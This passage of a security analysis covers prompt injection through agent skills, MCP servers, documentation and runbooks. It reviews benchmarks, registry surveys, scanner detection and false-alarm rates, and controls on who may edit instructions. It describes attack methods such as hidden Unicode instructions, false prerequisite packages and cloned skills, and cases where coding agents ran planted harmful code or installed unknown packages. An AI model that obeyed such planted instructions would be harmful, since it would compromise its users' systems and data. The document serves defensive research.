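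The bottom of the range is unreliable because most of the Codex runs failed for technical reasons and were counted as unsuccessful attacks. Leaving out the failed runs raises the overall attack success rate for Codex from 11.6% to about 30%, and for MiniMax-M2.5 on OpenHands from 27% to about 76%. These higher figures are not good estimates either, because the completed runs may not be typical of the rest. Codex's place at the bottom of the table is therefore not evidence that it was the safest.

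The framework made a large difference for GLM-4.7, which ran harmful code from 26 skills on Claude Code and 290 on OpenHands. Qu and colleagues conclude that a framework's protections are "nearly redundant" for a strongly aligned model, because Sonnet 4.6 refused only 5 skills on Claude Code that it then ran on OpenHands. But the number of skills whose harmful code Sonnet ran rose from 25 on Claude Code to 115 on OpenHands. In most of the additional cases, Sonnet had probably written the harmful code on Claude Code too, but not run it. A company that wants to avoid damage would therefore have good reason to keep the permission checks.

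A sandbox, which confines an agent to certain files, did not always help. Codex once wrote configuration files that would have directed later software installations to an attacker's server. The sandbox allowed this because the files were in a folder where Codex had permission to work. The frameworks' developers confirmed four vulnerabilities, including this one, and fixed two of them.

Sonnet 4.6 also graded the results, including its own. Two security experts graded a random tenth of the results without seeing the model's grades, and agreed with it closely. If a run appeared to succeed, the researchers repeated it at least three times and kept the result only if most of the repeats agreed. They did not do the same for refusals, so they filtered out chance successes but not chance refusals, and the reported success rates are probably a little low.

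After the main tests, Qu and colleagues ran the skills through a static scanner, which examines files without executing them. It caught 90.7% of the skills and missed 99. Of those 99, 27 (2.5% of the full set) also got past a model's own defences. Several of the researchers had helped develop the scanner. The team doesn't report how often the scanner flags harmless skills, so it is hard to judge how useful it would be on a registry where most skills are harmless.

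### What the three rates count

The studies differ in ways that make it misleading to rank their percentages.

| | Context Hub audit | Skill-Inject | PoisonedSkills |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counted as success | The package's name appeared in the project's files | The agent carried out the planted instruction | The agent wrote harmful code, whether or not it ran it |
| What the agent had to do | Fetch a named guide and follow its setup steps | Complete an ordinary task with the skill available | Process a file using the function that the skill described |
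| What the researchers assumed about delivery | A maintainer had accepted the guide | The user had installed the skill | The agent had found and loaded the skill |

The results for Haiku show how much the set-up matters. Haiku added the invented package in all 80 runs of the audit, while Haiku 4.5 followed only 8.6% of the contextual instructions in Skill-Inject when there was no policy. LAP names its models only by family, so the two versions may differ, but the tasks were also very different. In the audit, the system prompt told the agent to follow the documentation, and the package appeared throughout a guide that the user had asked for. In Skill-Inject, the harmful text was usually a small addition to a long skill.

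Shmueli did not run a version without the order to follow the documentation, so it is unclear how much that order contributed to Haiku's 100%. His prompts do resemble an employee's request to set up a server from a vendor's page, and the audit suggests that a small model given such a request may follow nearly anything that looks like part of the setup.

All three studies tested agents that had already received the tampered text. A company's risk also depends on whether someone accepts the guide or installs the skill. Researchers may also write better attacks than most criminals do. *SkillJect* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on malicious skills that people had published online. Only a small fraction of the planted instructions worked, and the agents refused or ignored most of the others. But Jia and colleagues also built a system that rewrote a skill after each failure,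 and its attacks succeeded far more often than handwritten ones. The low success rate of the published skills may therefore be due more to poor attacks than to the agents' ability to resist them.

A field test gives some evidence about delivery. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, by the security writer Schneier, relays an account of researchers who examined 8,265 files that websites publish to guide language models. 120 of these files named a software package or web domain that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names and uploaded packages that reported back when a computer ran them. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Records of which programs had started the installations showed that Claude, Codex and an agent called Hermes were involved.

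Nobody had told those agents to take part in an experiment, and the errors in the files were the websites' own mistakes, not the result of tampering. The test supports the most important assumption in the Context Hub audit, that agents at real companies will install an unknown package because a document names it. The researchers could not calculate a success rate because they could not count the agents that read the same files and installed nothing.

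### How far a model's own resistance goes

The earlier estimate of a 0.7% yearly risk for the operations agent assumed that it would follow half of all planted edits. The estimate would fall to about 0.03% at a rate of 2.3%, the lowest at which any combination in PoisonedSkills ran harmful code, and double to 1.4% at Haiku's rate of 100%. All three studies planted their text in skills or outside documentation rather than in a runbook or system prompt, so the company's own figure could lie outside this range.

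A low success rate can also understate the risk, depending on what it is a share of. The 2.3% in PoisonedSkills is the share of skills that worked, which was 25 skills, and most of the repeat runs confirmed each one. An attacker who tested a batch of skills before publishing would choose one of those 25, and its chance of working would be far higher than 2.3%.

A model that resists tampered instructions most of the time protects a single session much better than it protects a team. The 38% for Opus in the Context Hub audit is a share of repeated runs with the same guide. If five developers each used that guide once, and their runs were independent, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one would end up with a tampered CLAUDE.md. That developer could then commit the file to the shared repository, where it would load for the other four.

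Using several models to check each other would help, though less than one would expect from their separate failure rates. In Qu and colleagues' study, each of the three models tested on Claude Code wrote or ran harmful code from 13–21% of the skills, but only 17 skills (1.6%) got past all three. If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, about 5 would have. The models miss some of the same tampering, particularly when it resembles routine configuration, which attackers would have most reason to imitate.

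Telling the model which text to distrust is easy and can help. After Qu and colleagues reported their results, the OpenHands team added a warning to the system message that repository content is untrusted. The model then refused all three attacks that had worked in the report. However, three cases are very few, and most models still had substantial failure rates under the prohibiting policies in Skill-Inject. Such a warning also doesn't protect against a tampered runbook, because the agent is supposed to trust runbooks.

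All of these tests predate current models. The newest models in the three studies are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and Forever Security's more recent rates from the Downloads folder come from a different instruction file for each product. Newer models may well resist better, but in Skill-Inject one newer model resisted less than its predecessor. With no policy in place, Gemini 3 Flash followed 67.6% of contextual instructions, compared with 37.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also completed 93.5% of its users' tasks, up from 70.7%. It had become better at following skills, including the harmful instructions in them. Schmotz and colleagues have published their benchmark, so a company can run it on the model its agent uses now.

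## Surveys of public registries of skills and tools

The experiments began with an agent that had already loaded a tampered skill. A company's chance of installing one depends partly on how many the registries contain. Several teams have tried to count them, and their headline rates range from about 0.1% to more than a third, mostly because they count different things.

Researchers surveying a registry usually copy what it lists, run an automated scan to flag suspicious items, and then examine the flagged items to confirm which are malicious. Some teams publish the percentage of items flagged, and others publish the percentage confirmed as malicious.

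### From 98,380 skills to 157

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) reports a survey that went through all three steps. In January, the researchers copied 98,380 skills from two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which list skills found in public GitHub repositories.

The researchers searched the skills for 14 patterns, such as reading login keys or sending data to an outside address. They used a language model to help check the written instructions, because harmful instructions can take many forms. This flagged 4,287 skills (4.4%). The researchers then ran each flagged skill in an isolated environment that contained fake credentials, and 762 did something suspicious. Two of the researchers reviewed these and confirmed 157 as malicious.

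The 157 skills make up 0.16% of the collection, or about one skill in 630. A single actor who imitated well-known brands was responsible for 85 of them (54.1%). Without that actor, the rate would have been 0.07%.

The count of 157 malicious skills is probably too low. Liu and colleagues ran only the flagged skills and classed the other 94,093 as likely benign. If one in 1,000 of those were malicious, the total would rise by 94, or 60%. Each run also lasted at most 60 seconds, so a malicious skill that did nothing harmful in that time would have passed.

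The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. Liu and colleagues treat the removals as independent validation of their dataset, but the support is weak because neither registry vets skills centrally, and deleting whatever a research team reports takes a registry very little effort.

### Flawed, flagged and confirmed malicious

The most quoted figure comes from Snyk, a security company that makes a scanner for skills. In a technical report, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,984 skills that ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent, had hosted at any time up to 3 February 2026. They confirmed 76 malicious payloads. In an article about the same research, Snyk wrote that 36.82% of the skills had "at least one security flaw".

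Snyk found a flaw in 1,467 of the 3,984 skills it scanned, but its definition of a flaw includes passwords left in a skill's text, careless handling of access keys and reading content that strangers can edit. The scan flagged 17.7% of ClawHub's skills for the last of these, so a legitimate skill that summarises forum posts could count as flawed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write that these lower-level categories "flag risk exposure rather than malicious intent".

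Their report also describes the 36.82% differently, as the share of skills with an issue "of another severity level" than critical. If that were right, the share with any issue could be as high as 50%, depending on how many skills had both critical and non-critical issues. Elsewhere the report describes the calculation as covering issues of any level, so Snyk's version is probably correct.

Other writers have misreported the flaws as attacks. Obot's *The New Supply Chain Frontier*, a vendor's blog post, refers to "1,467 malicious payloads", which is 19 times the number that Snyk's researchers confirmed.

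| What the survey counted | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 3,984 skills | Liu and colleagues, 98,380 skills |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed at any level of severity | 1,467 (36.8%) | Not counted |
| Flagged as possibly malicious | 534 (13.4%) | 4,287 (4.4%) |
| Confirmed malicious | 76 (1.9%) | 157 (0.16%) |

The confirmed rates still differ by a factor of 12. ClawHub had been the target of coordinated malware campaigns, and only 8 of the 76 skills in Snyk's total were still available there when the report came out. The total is also a minimum, because the researchers didn't have time to review every flagged skill.

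Several other published rates are hard to use because the counting rules are loose or the denominator is unclear. The security vendor Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first few weeks carried malicious payloads, according to Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, another vendor. Straiker, which sells AI security, put the rate on ClawHub at about 5%, but that includes skills it called "grey-area dangerous".

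Some skills are hard to classify as malicious or benign. Unit 42 describes one that advised users on banks and brokers. The skill first fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's website, and it always recommended them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. Unit 42 treated the skill as malicious, but a survey that looked only for stolen data or damaged files might not.

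Counting what skills can do gives even higher numbers. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports that Noma Security checked hundreds of popular skills and Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers for eight kinds of risky capability. Most of the widely used skills had at least one. The most common was the ability to change data, which an operations agent needs to do its job.

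A later academic survey found a rate close to that of Liu and colleagues. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned about 134,000 skills in three marketplaces and confirmed 131 as malicious, or about 0.1%. Including another 80 skills that contained tools for attacking other systems would raise the rate to 0.16%. They report a precision of 83%, but 131 is only 36% of the 359 flagged skills that people reviewed, so the 83% must have been calculated on a different base.

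The best-supported estimate for large collections drawn from several sources is about one or two skills in 1,000. This is a minimum, because Etteib and colleagues set their detector to raise few alarms and looked mainly for harmful instructions, largely leaving attacks through code to others.

The estimate may also be out of date, because most of the skills now on the skillsmp.com registry were added after Liu and colleagues took their snapshot. The registry had 73,193 skills then and more than 1.6 million by the time of a later study, *MalSkillBench*.

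### False prerequisites and repeat publishers

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied what malicious skills do, not how common they are. For *MalSkillBench*, they gathered 703 malicious skills from public registries and sharing platforms, of which 607 (86.3%) used a false prerequisite. This is a program that the skill's instructions falsely list as required, often under a name that sounds like part of OpenClaw. An agent or user who installs it gets malware.

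The 86.3% is a share of 703 skills that were all malicious, so it can't be used to estimate how many skills in a registry are dangerous. The benchmark's total of 3,944 malicious skills is even less suitable, because the researchers generated 3,214 of them for testing.

Two accounts were responsible for 81% of the 703 skills. The false prerequisite may therefore be common only because very few people favor it, and it could quickly become less common if they switched to another method. Snyk's researchers found similar repetition on ClawHub, where one party had created more than 40 skills with the same pattern. Their count of 76 treats copies published under different names as separate skills.

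Counting publishers as well as skills would give a better idea of how many attackers there are. Suppose a registry has 1,000 skills, and the only malicious ones are 20 copies uploaded by one person. The rate of malicious skills is 2%, but removing that publisher would bring it to zero, at least until the person opened another account.

The surveys' findings appear to conflict on whether these attackers rely on instructions. Guo and colleagues found almost no prompt injection in their 703 skills, while Snyk's scanner detected it in 91% of the 76 confirmed cases. Much of this gap may come from how the surveys label attacks. Guo and colleagues generally classify a false prerequisite as impersonating a software dependency, though they also give one as an example of prompt injection.

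An agent that installs a false prerequisite is following a planted instruction, however the attack is classified, and the program it installs then does the damage. Snyk's figures are consistent with this, since all 76 confirmed cases also contained malicious code.

### Instructions, code and unknown owners

OX Security, which sells tools for securing software supply chains, compared skills with other kinds of components. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, drawn from npm, PyPI (the main registry for Python code), MCP servers and skills. The table shows what OX found in the components it flagged.

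| | Flagged MCP servers | Flagged skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |

Tool poisoning means planting instructions for the agent in a tool's description. Among skills, 44% also contained instructions to send data out, though it is unclear how much this group overlaps with the 26%.

These percentages are shares of the flagged components, not of the 542,207. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report how many components OX flagged, so 26% of flagged skills could mean 26 skills or 2,600. The figures describe how suspicious components work but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

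The 0% in the second row does not rule out harmful code in the flagged skills. Many npm and PyPI packages can run code as soon as someone installs or loads them, but a skill is a folder of files whose scripts normally run when the agent calls them. OX's comparison supports the narrower conclusion that a scanner which looks only for code that runs on installation would miss what is wrong with these skills.

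OX could identify a source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. A company that tried to list everyone who can change its agent's instructions could not name the owner of about three servers in ten. Knowing the owner doesn't make a server safe, but it gives the company someone to contact and a history to check.

OX also found that 67% ran on infrastructure controlled by the publisher, so outsiders cannot verify the code in use. This appears to be a share of MCP servers, though the article is not explicit.

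### New malicious components and hijacked ones

According to OX, 82% were malicious in the first version it observed. Infosecurity Magazine does not say here either what the 82% is a share of. The figure makes sense only as a share of the components that OX judged malicious, since 82% of all 542,207 components, or even of all MCP servers, would mean that most of them were malicious.

On that reading, most attackers in the sample created their own components and did not need to steal an account. Login security for established publishers would not have stopped them. Comparing versions would not have helped either, because there was no earlier clean version. TrojanPony also involved many more fake copies than repositories altered through a stolen token.

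The 82% may be too high, because the first version OX observed was not necessarily the first one published. If OX began recording versions in July, a package hijacked in June would look malicious from the start.

The remaining 18% can't all be attributed to hijacking. The cloned skills that Zenity reported on skills.sh in August 2026 also started out clean, but attackers controlled them from the beginning. TechRadar reports that Zenity also found "hundreds" of reserved or empty package names that it believed attackers were keeping for later use. A survey that collected its data before the attackers used those names would find nothing malicious in them.

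Hijacked packages are a smaller share of malicious components, but each one can reach far more people because it already has users. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) describes an example from 17 November in which an attacker published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework package, which had 192,534 monthly downloads. When PyPI quarantined one version, the attacker was still able to publish the other. The payload was credential-stealing code, so the attack didn't require an agent to follow an instruction.

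As an invented example, suppose that 82 new malicious packages get 50 downloads each and 18 hijacked ones get 10,000 each. The hijacked packages would make up 18% of the malicious packages but about 98% of their downloads.

The two kinds also need different responses. Microsoft's users could go back to version 1.26.0, the last clean release, and those who had pinned that version would not have received the malicious ones. Pinning a component that was malicious from its first version would only preserve the malicious text or code, so the company's main chance to avoid harm is before it installs the component.

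### Install counts and private sources

Zenity reported 1.7 million installs for one family of cloned skills. That figure doesn't measure the number of victims, partly because it includes installs from before the attackers added anything harmful. Noma points out that skills are usually static files that people update by hand, whereas an MCP server set to use the latest version can fetch new code every time the agent loads it. Some people who installed the clones early may therefore still have had the clean version.

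Security scanners and services that copy the registry also download packages. Published skills told agents to run react-codeshift, a package that did not exist. Aikido, a security vendor, registered the name and recorded about 74 downloads on the first day and 12 over the next five days. An unused package normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day and then none, so Aikido attributes only the later 12, fewer than one in seven of the total, to agents following a skill.

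Aikido found the same mistaken command in 237 repositories, but almost all of them were direct copies of one original. Counting affected repositories can make one error look like hundreds. Attackers can also inflate download numbers, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against treating popularity as evidence of safety.

They also scanned the 100 most used skills on skills.sh and found no critical issues. These popular skills look cleaner than ClawHub's, 13.4% of which had one. But we can infer little from this about how many popular skills are malicious, because at Liu and colleagues' rate of 0.16%, a random sample of 100 skills would have an 85% chance of containing no malicious ones.

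In the running example, these surveys cover only one of the operations agent's four instruction sources, the skill from a registry. Liu and colleagues left out private repositories and skills that companies distribute internally, and a survey of a public registry cannot cover a company's wiki or system prompt. The rates therefore don't measure how often insiders or intruders edit those sources.

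## How well reviewers and scanners detect tampering

A company can check an instruction source before its agent uses it, either by having someone read it or by running a scanner over it. Published tests suggest that readers easily miss instructions that look like ordinary documentation. The scanners that catch the most tampering also flag many harmless texts, so someone has to sort through the alerts.

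### Text that a reviewer cannot see

Reviewing a file helps only if the reviewer and the agent read the same text. Unicode, the standard that computers use to represent text, includes characters with no visible shape. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes how Pillar Security used such characters to hide instructions in a rules file, the code editor Cursor's version of an instruction file, which looked harmless on screen. When the researchers asked Cursor for a simple web page, it added a script from an outside site without mentioning it in its reply. GitHub's pull-request pages did not show the hidden characters either, so a reviewer could have approved the file without seeing them.

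Pillar reported the problem to Cursor and GitHub, and published its own scanner for rules files with the finding. Cursor replied that the risk was the users' responsibility, and did not change its view after Pillar sent a more detailed demonstration. GitHub at first gave a similar answer about suggestions from Copilot, its coding assistant. Users could have found the script by reading the finished page, but they could not have seen where it came from.

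On 1 May 2025 GitHub began showing a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text. GitHub (2025) advised reviewers to open such files in an editor like VS Code, which highlights the hidden characters by default, and to check that the characters are necessary. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) had announced a narrower warning about characters that change the direction of text and can make code appear in a different order from the one in which it is processed. Both warnings appear on GitHub's website, so they do not help a developer who downloads a repository and starts an agent without viewing the file there.

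Aikido found commits to real GitHub projects in which attackers had added an invisible payload alongside ordinary documentation updates and version changes. The payload was code, but a reviewer who missed it would probably have missed hidden instructions too.

Visible characters can also mislead. heise online's *New attack scam on GitHub and Co* reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, warned that someone could make a web address lead to a different site by replacing a letter with a nearly identical one from another alphabet. Stenberg wrote in a comment under his *detecting malicious unicode* (2025) that GitHub's new warning did not help with this. GitHub told him it was working on a fix.

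Software can handle both problems fairly well because it can list every character outside the expected set. Harmful instructions written in plain, visible words are much harder to find.

### Visible instructions that readers miss

In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice such instructions. They edited README files, the introductory documentation of software projects, to include instructions to leak private data, and checked that the additions looked plausible in context. Fifteen people from a European university, mostly with backgrounds in computing or engineering, each reviewed three files. The researchers asked them to point out sentences that needed clarification, revision or removal.

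Nobody identified a planted instruction as suspicious in any of the 45 reviews. Participants noticed nothing abnormal in 24 reviews, commented only on grammar or awkward phrasing in 18, and vaguely sensed that something was inappropriate in the other three. An agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7, a much older model than today's, sent out private data in up to 85% of tests with files of this kind.

Because the study had only 15 participants, the true detection rate among similar readers could be as high as about 18%. The researchers avoided mentioning security because people who expect an attack look harder for one. The study is therefore a reasonable model of a colleague who approves a documentation change after checking that it reads well. It did not measure how often reviewers detect tampering when they know that an agent will follow the text and are looking for harmful steps.

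Trained reviewers looking for harm often disagree about what they find. Etteib and colleagues had two people with computer-security experience review 359 flagged skills, and 121 cases (34%) remained in dispute. In *SKILLSECURER*, Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026) gave three reviewers 100 scanner findings that already quoted the relevant passage, and the reviewers split two to one on 29. Most of the findings they rejected depended on assumptions about what an attacker could control.

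Unlike these experts, a colleague who reviews a runbook edit knows which servers belong to the company and can ask the author why a step changed. But the colleague has to be suspicious enough to ask. The reviewers who missed the February 2025 change to Grok's system prompt worked at the same company as the person who made it.

### How the scanners work

Pattern-based (static) scanners check a text and its scripts for known warning signs, such as particular phrases, risky commands or stored passwords. They are fast, cheap to run and give the same answer each time, but they can find only what someone has written a rule for. When Mecca and colleagues ran Cisco's scanner without a language model on 165 skills with planted instructions, it flagged only one, because that skill contained a stock phrase about ignoring previous instructions.

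Model-based scanners use a language model to judge whether a skill's instructions make sense for its stated task. This suits the problem better, because the same step can be harmless in one skill and an attack in another. For example, uploading files makes sense in a skill that publishes websites but not in one that checks spelling.

Behavioural methods run the skill in an isolated environment and record the files it opens, the programs it starts and the addresses it contacts. They can catch well-disguised code, but only if it does something harmful during the test. They are less useful for attacks that change only what an agent writes. Guo and colleagues, who ran skills this way to build their benchmark, typically found seven matching traces for each code attack. For planted instructions, they had to rely on the agent's written output, and they mostly used another model to assess it.

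Etteib and colleagues reduced the cost of model-based scanning by having a larger model judge only part of each skill. A small model first reads the whole skill, and the detector measures how much each passage influences that model's processing, known as attention. The larger model then judges the five highest-ranking passages. The researchers reasoned that an agent will follow a planted instruction only if it draws the agent's attention. Scanning about 134,000 skills cost an estimated $34.

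### What the largest benchmark measured

In Guo and colleagues' benchmark, MalSkillBench, static scanners caught 21–35% of all 3,944 malicious skills, including those with harmful code, while model-based detectors caught up to 98%. Mecca and colleagues instead describe these figures as detection rates for prompt-injection and agent-control attacks. The table shows the overall results beside those for prompt injection alone, where Guo and colleagues report them.

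| Scanner | Uses a language model | Malicious skills caught | Prompt-injection skills caught | Harmless skills flagged, of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Yes | 98.4% | 97.6% | 937 (23.4%) |
| Cisco, with model | Yes | 92.7% | 83.1% | 1,465 (36.6%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Yes | 86.6% | 74.8% | 620 (15.5%) |
| Cisco, static | No | 35.6% | 18.7% | 384 (9.6%) |
| Snyk Agent Scan | No | 28.7% | – | 82 (2.1%) |
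| VirusTotal | No | 21.6% | – | 4 (0.1%) |

Using a model improves detection. Adding one to Cisco's scanner raised its detection rate for prompt injection from 18.7% to 83.1%. The paper's abstract states that the strongest detector "collapses" on prompt injection, but in its results Sentry caught 97.6%.

These figures may still overstate how well the model-based scanners detect attacks. Guo and colleagues used a language model to generate most of the prompt-injection skills, then kept only those whose attacks were confirmed in a test run, usually by another model. This would have excluded most attacks too subtle for that model to recognise. Two of the three model-based scanners also missed most instructions to put false or biased content into the agent's answers. Cisco caught 32.1% of these and AI-Infra-Guard 35.8%.

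The choice of test set can reverse the scanners' ranking. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, caught 87.9% of the 703 malicious skills the researchers had collected from real registries, while AI-Infra-Guard caught 74.0%. Most of those skills delivered ordinary malware, which antivirus programs recognise well. A company worried about an edited runbook would learn little from VirusTotal's result, or from the 90.7% that Qu and colleagues reported for a static scanner, which was also tested on skills.

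General prompt injection detectors did not work well on skills. Many of them look for instructions in text that should contain only information, but a skill consists of instructions. One, Attention Tracker, flagged all 4,000 harmless skills. Kao and colleagues had a similar problem with README files. None of the 12 rule-based scanners and six language models they tried was reliable without raising too many false alarms.

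### Two newer detectors

Mecca and colleagues built SkillSecurer, a scanner that has a language model read the whole skill, quote the passage behind each finding and propose a correction. They tested it on 345 skills with known planted instructions, 165 from Skill-Inject and 180 generated by another model. With Claude Sonnet 5 as its model, SkillSecurer found all 345, at 7 to 9 cents per skill.

The researchers counted a success only if the scanner identified the planted passage. This is a better test than counting any alert, because a scanner can flag a skill for an unrelated reason. Cisco's scanner, using the same model, flagged all 165 Skill-Inject skills but identified the planted instruction in only about 79% of them. NVIDIA's SkillSpector identified it in about 99%, so SkillSecurer's lead over its closest competitor was small.

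The perfect score also depended on favourable conditions. The researchers chose Sonnet 5 because it had done best on the same 165 Skill-Inject skills. They built the other 180 from skills in which SkillSecurer had found nothing wrong, so the planted text was less likely to be missed among other problems. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, SkillSecurer found 97.0% of the Skill-Inject instructions and 91.7% of the generated ones. The researchers could not use Claude Fable 5 because its cybersecurity safeguards blocked the task.

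The scanner SkillSecurer flagged 45 of 130 skills (35%) that an earlier project had classed as normal. Reviewers confirmed 74 of the 87 findings in these skills as security weaknesses, but none appeared to be malicious. Among 954 popular skills on skills.sh, the scanner flagged 168 (17.6%), and reviewers confirmed 84 of a sample of 100 findings. These too were weaknesses, such as careless handling of passwords, rather than deliberate attacks, so the confirmed findings are useful for improving skills but did not uncover tampering.

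The attention-based detector makes the opposite trade-off. Etteib and colleagues set its threshold high so that people could review every alert. They report 83% precision (the share of alerts that are correct), based on 131 malicious skills and 27 false alarms. This figure excludes the 80 tools for attacking other systems and the 121 disputed cases. Precision would fall to 47% if all the disputed skills were harmless and rise to 90% if all were malicious.

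The high threshold also makes the detector miss many malicious skills. In the laboratory, it caught 11 of 21 (52%) when it checked five passages from each skill and 12 when it checked ten, with no false alarms.

### Why most alerts can be false

A scanner can be right about nearly every skill and still produce mostly false alerts, because malicious skills are rare. Let *p* be the share of skills that are malicious, *r* the share of malicious skills that the scanner catches, and *f* the share of harmless skills that it flags. The share of its alerts that are real is

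*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

At the 0.16% rate from Liu and colleagues' registry survey, a registry of 100,000 skills would contain 160 malicious ones. A scanner that catches 98% of malicious skills and flags 2% of harmless ones would catch 157 of them, but it would also flag 1,997 of the 99,840 harmless skills. Only about 7% of the 2,154 alerts would be correct.

The table compares this example with two detectors with published measurements. The figures for the attention-based detector count every disputed skill as a false alarm and again exclude the tools for attacking other systems.

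| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, of 160 | Harmless skills flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed: catches 98%, flags 2% | 157 | 1,997 | 7% |
| Sentry, full mode | 157 | 23,387 | 0.7% |
| Attention-based detector | 84 | 110 | 43% |

The assumed scanner is better than any in Guo and colleagues' benchmark. Snyk's scanner had a false-alarm rate of about 2% but caught only 28.7% of the malicious skills. Sentry's false-alarm rate may be overstated, because the benchmark counted popular skills that had passed ClawHub's screening as harmless, and some may have had real weaknesses. A team looking for attacks would still have to read those alerts. Similarly, only 157 of the 4,287 skills that Liu and colleagues flagged in their survey (3.7%) proved to be malicious.

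If each alert took 15 minutes to check, the 2,154 alerts in the example would take one person more than 13 working weeks. The first 20 alerts would have a 22% chance of all being false. After 20 false alerts, a reviewer might reasonably start to skim, and would then be more likely to dismiss a real attack. A small team responsible for a whole registry might therefore do better with a detector that misses half the attacks than with one that produces more alerts than the team can check.

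The company in the running example would have fewer false alarms to check than a registry because it installs few skills. If it considered 50 a year, the assumed scanner would raise about one false alarm and Sentry about 12. The company could check all of these by hand, so it could use a more sensitive scanner than a registry could.

Its wiki is harder to scan. Suppose the 240 wiki editors make 2,000 changes a year to pages the agent follows. A 2% false-alarm rate would produce 40 false alarms a year, quite possibly in a year with no real attacks. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for runbooks, and it could well be higher than 2%, because a scanner cannot distinguish the alarming steps the company has authorised from those it has not.

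### What a clean scan covers

A clean result from the assumed scanner would lower the chance that an ordinary skill is malicious from about 1 in 600 to about 1 in 30,000. This assumes that a malicious skill is as easy to detect as those in the tests, and that its text stays the same after the scan.

Attackers can test a skill against many of the scanners their victims use and publish it only if it passes. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that the security firm Trail of Bits got past several deployed scanners in June 2026. Detection rates measured on a fixed set of attacks therefore probably overstate how often scanners catch attackers who test first. If a scanner had only a 30% chance of catching such an attacker's skill, a clean result would hardly change the odds that the skill was malicious.

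Even a perfect scanner can check a text only as it is at the time of the scan. AIR's landing-page skill passed its scans because the outside page was still harmless. Mecca and colleagues state that SkillSecurer cannot detect later changes to outside content. Scanning again would help only if the scan ran between the change and the agent's next fetch of the page, and if the site showed the scanner and the agent the same text.

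Scanners can at least identify skills that depend on text outside the scanned package. On skills.sh, Snyk's scanner flagged 263 of the 954 popular skills for reading content from third parties. Mecca and colleagues consider this rule too broad to show that anything is wrong, but it is a useful starting point for a company worried about later changes to that content.

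## Controlling who can edit instructions

Models sometimes follow tampered instructions and reviewers often miss them, so a company also needs to limit who can edit the instructions. It can do this directly for its system prompt and runbooks because it owns them. Most of the controls come from ordinary software and identity security. There is good data on sign-in security from ordinary accounts, and experiments have partly tested permission checks on agents. The case for the other controls rests on reasoning, a few incidents and official advice.

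### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed advice is in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The agencies advise organisations to give each agent only the access its task needs, use credentials that expire, record what agents do and keep a way to return to an earlier version. They don't provide measurements of how well this works or say who should be allowed to edit a system prompt. Their access advice is mostly about what an agent may do, so a company has to extend it to the people who instruct the agent.

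The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, but it distinguishes requirements, marked "shall", from recommendations, marked "should". It requires version control for AI assets but only recommends a log of changes to system prompts. ETSI (2025), a standards body, has since put many of the code's provisions into a European standard, almost word for word.

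More specific guidance is still being written. NIST, the US standards agency, is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated in October 2026, lists planned versions for single agents and groups of agents, but the drafts so far are a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI. The NCSC published practical advice on agents in August 2026 and described it as interim.

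### Listing the sources and reducing the number of editors

The UK code and the ETSI standard both require organisations to keep an inventory of their AI assets and the connections between them. For an agent, this should include every file, page and database field it takes instructions from, who can edit each one, and what each one imports or links to. A company needs to know which pages its agent follows before it can protect them. Software inventories typically leave out instruction files, according to devopsabcs-engineering, a GitHub project that publishes security guidance for coding agents.

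A list that staff compile by hand soon goes out of date. The six agencies recommend logging which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. A company could build its inventory from those logs instead. In the running example, the logs might show that the operations agent followed only 30 of the wiki's pages in the past year.

The company could then move those 30 pages to a separate space with its own editing rights. All 240 wiki editors could still change reference pages and suggest changes to runbooks, but only, say, six could publish a runbook. At the 0.5% yearly takeover rate assumed earlier, the chance that an intruder gets at least one account with that right would fall from about 70% to about 3%. The number of employees who could tamper with a runbook on their own would fall from 240 to six.

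This would slow corrections. An engineer who found a mistake during a 3 a.m. outage would have to wake one of the six. The engineer could meanwhile do the corrected step by hand, but the agent would have to wait for the published version.

Separate spaces help only if the agent takes instructions from the restricted one alone. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the NCSC, that current language models do not enforce a boundary between instructions and data. If the agent's search tool covers the whole wiki, a line on an unrestricted page could still redirect the agent. It is safer to limit the tool to the restricted space whenever the agent can make serious changes.

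The six editors don't need edit access all the time. Someone who updates runbooks for two hours a month could request access for those two hours and have it about 0.3% of the time. If access expires, people who change jobs also lose it. However, an intruder with an editor's account could make the same request, so someone else should have to approve it.

### Sign-in and tokens

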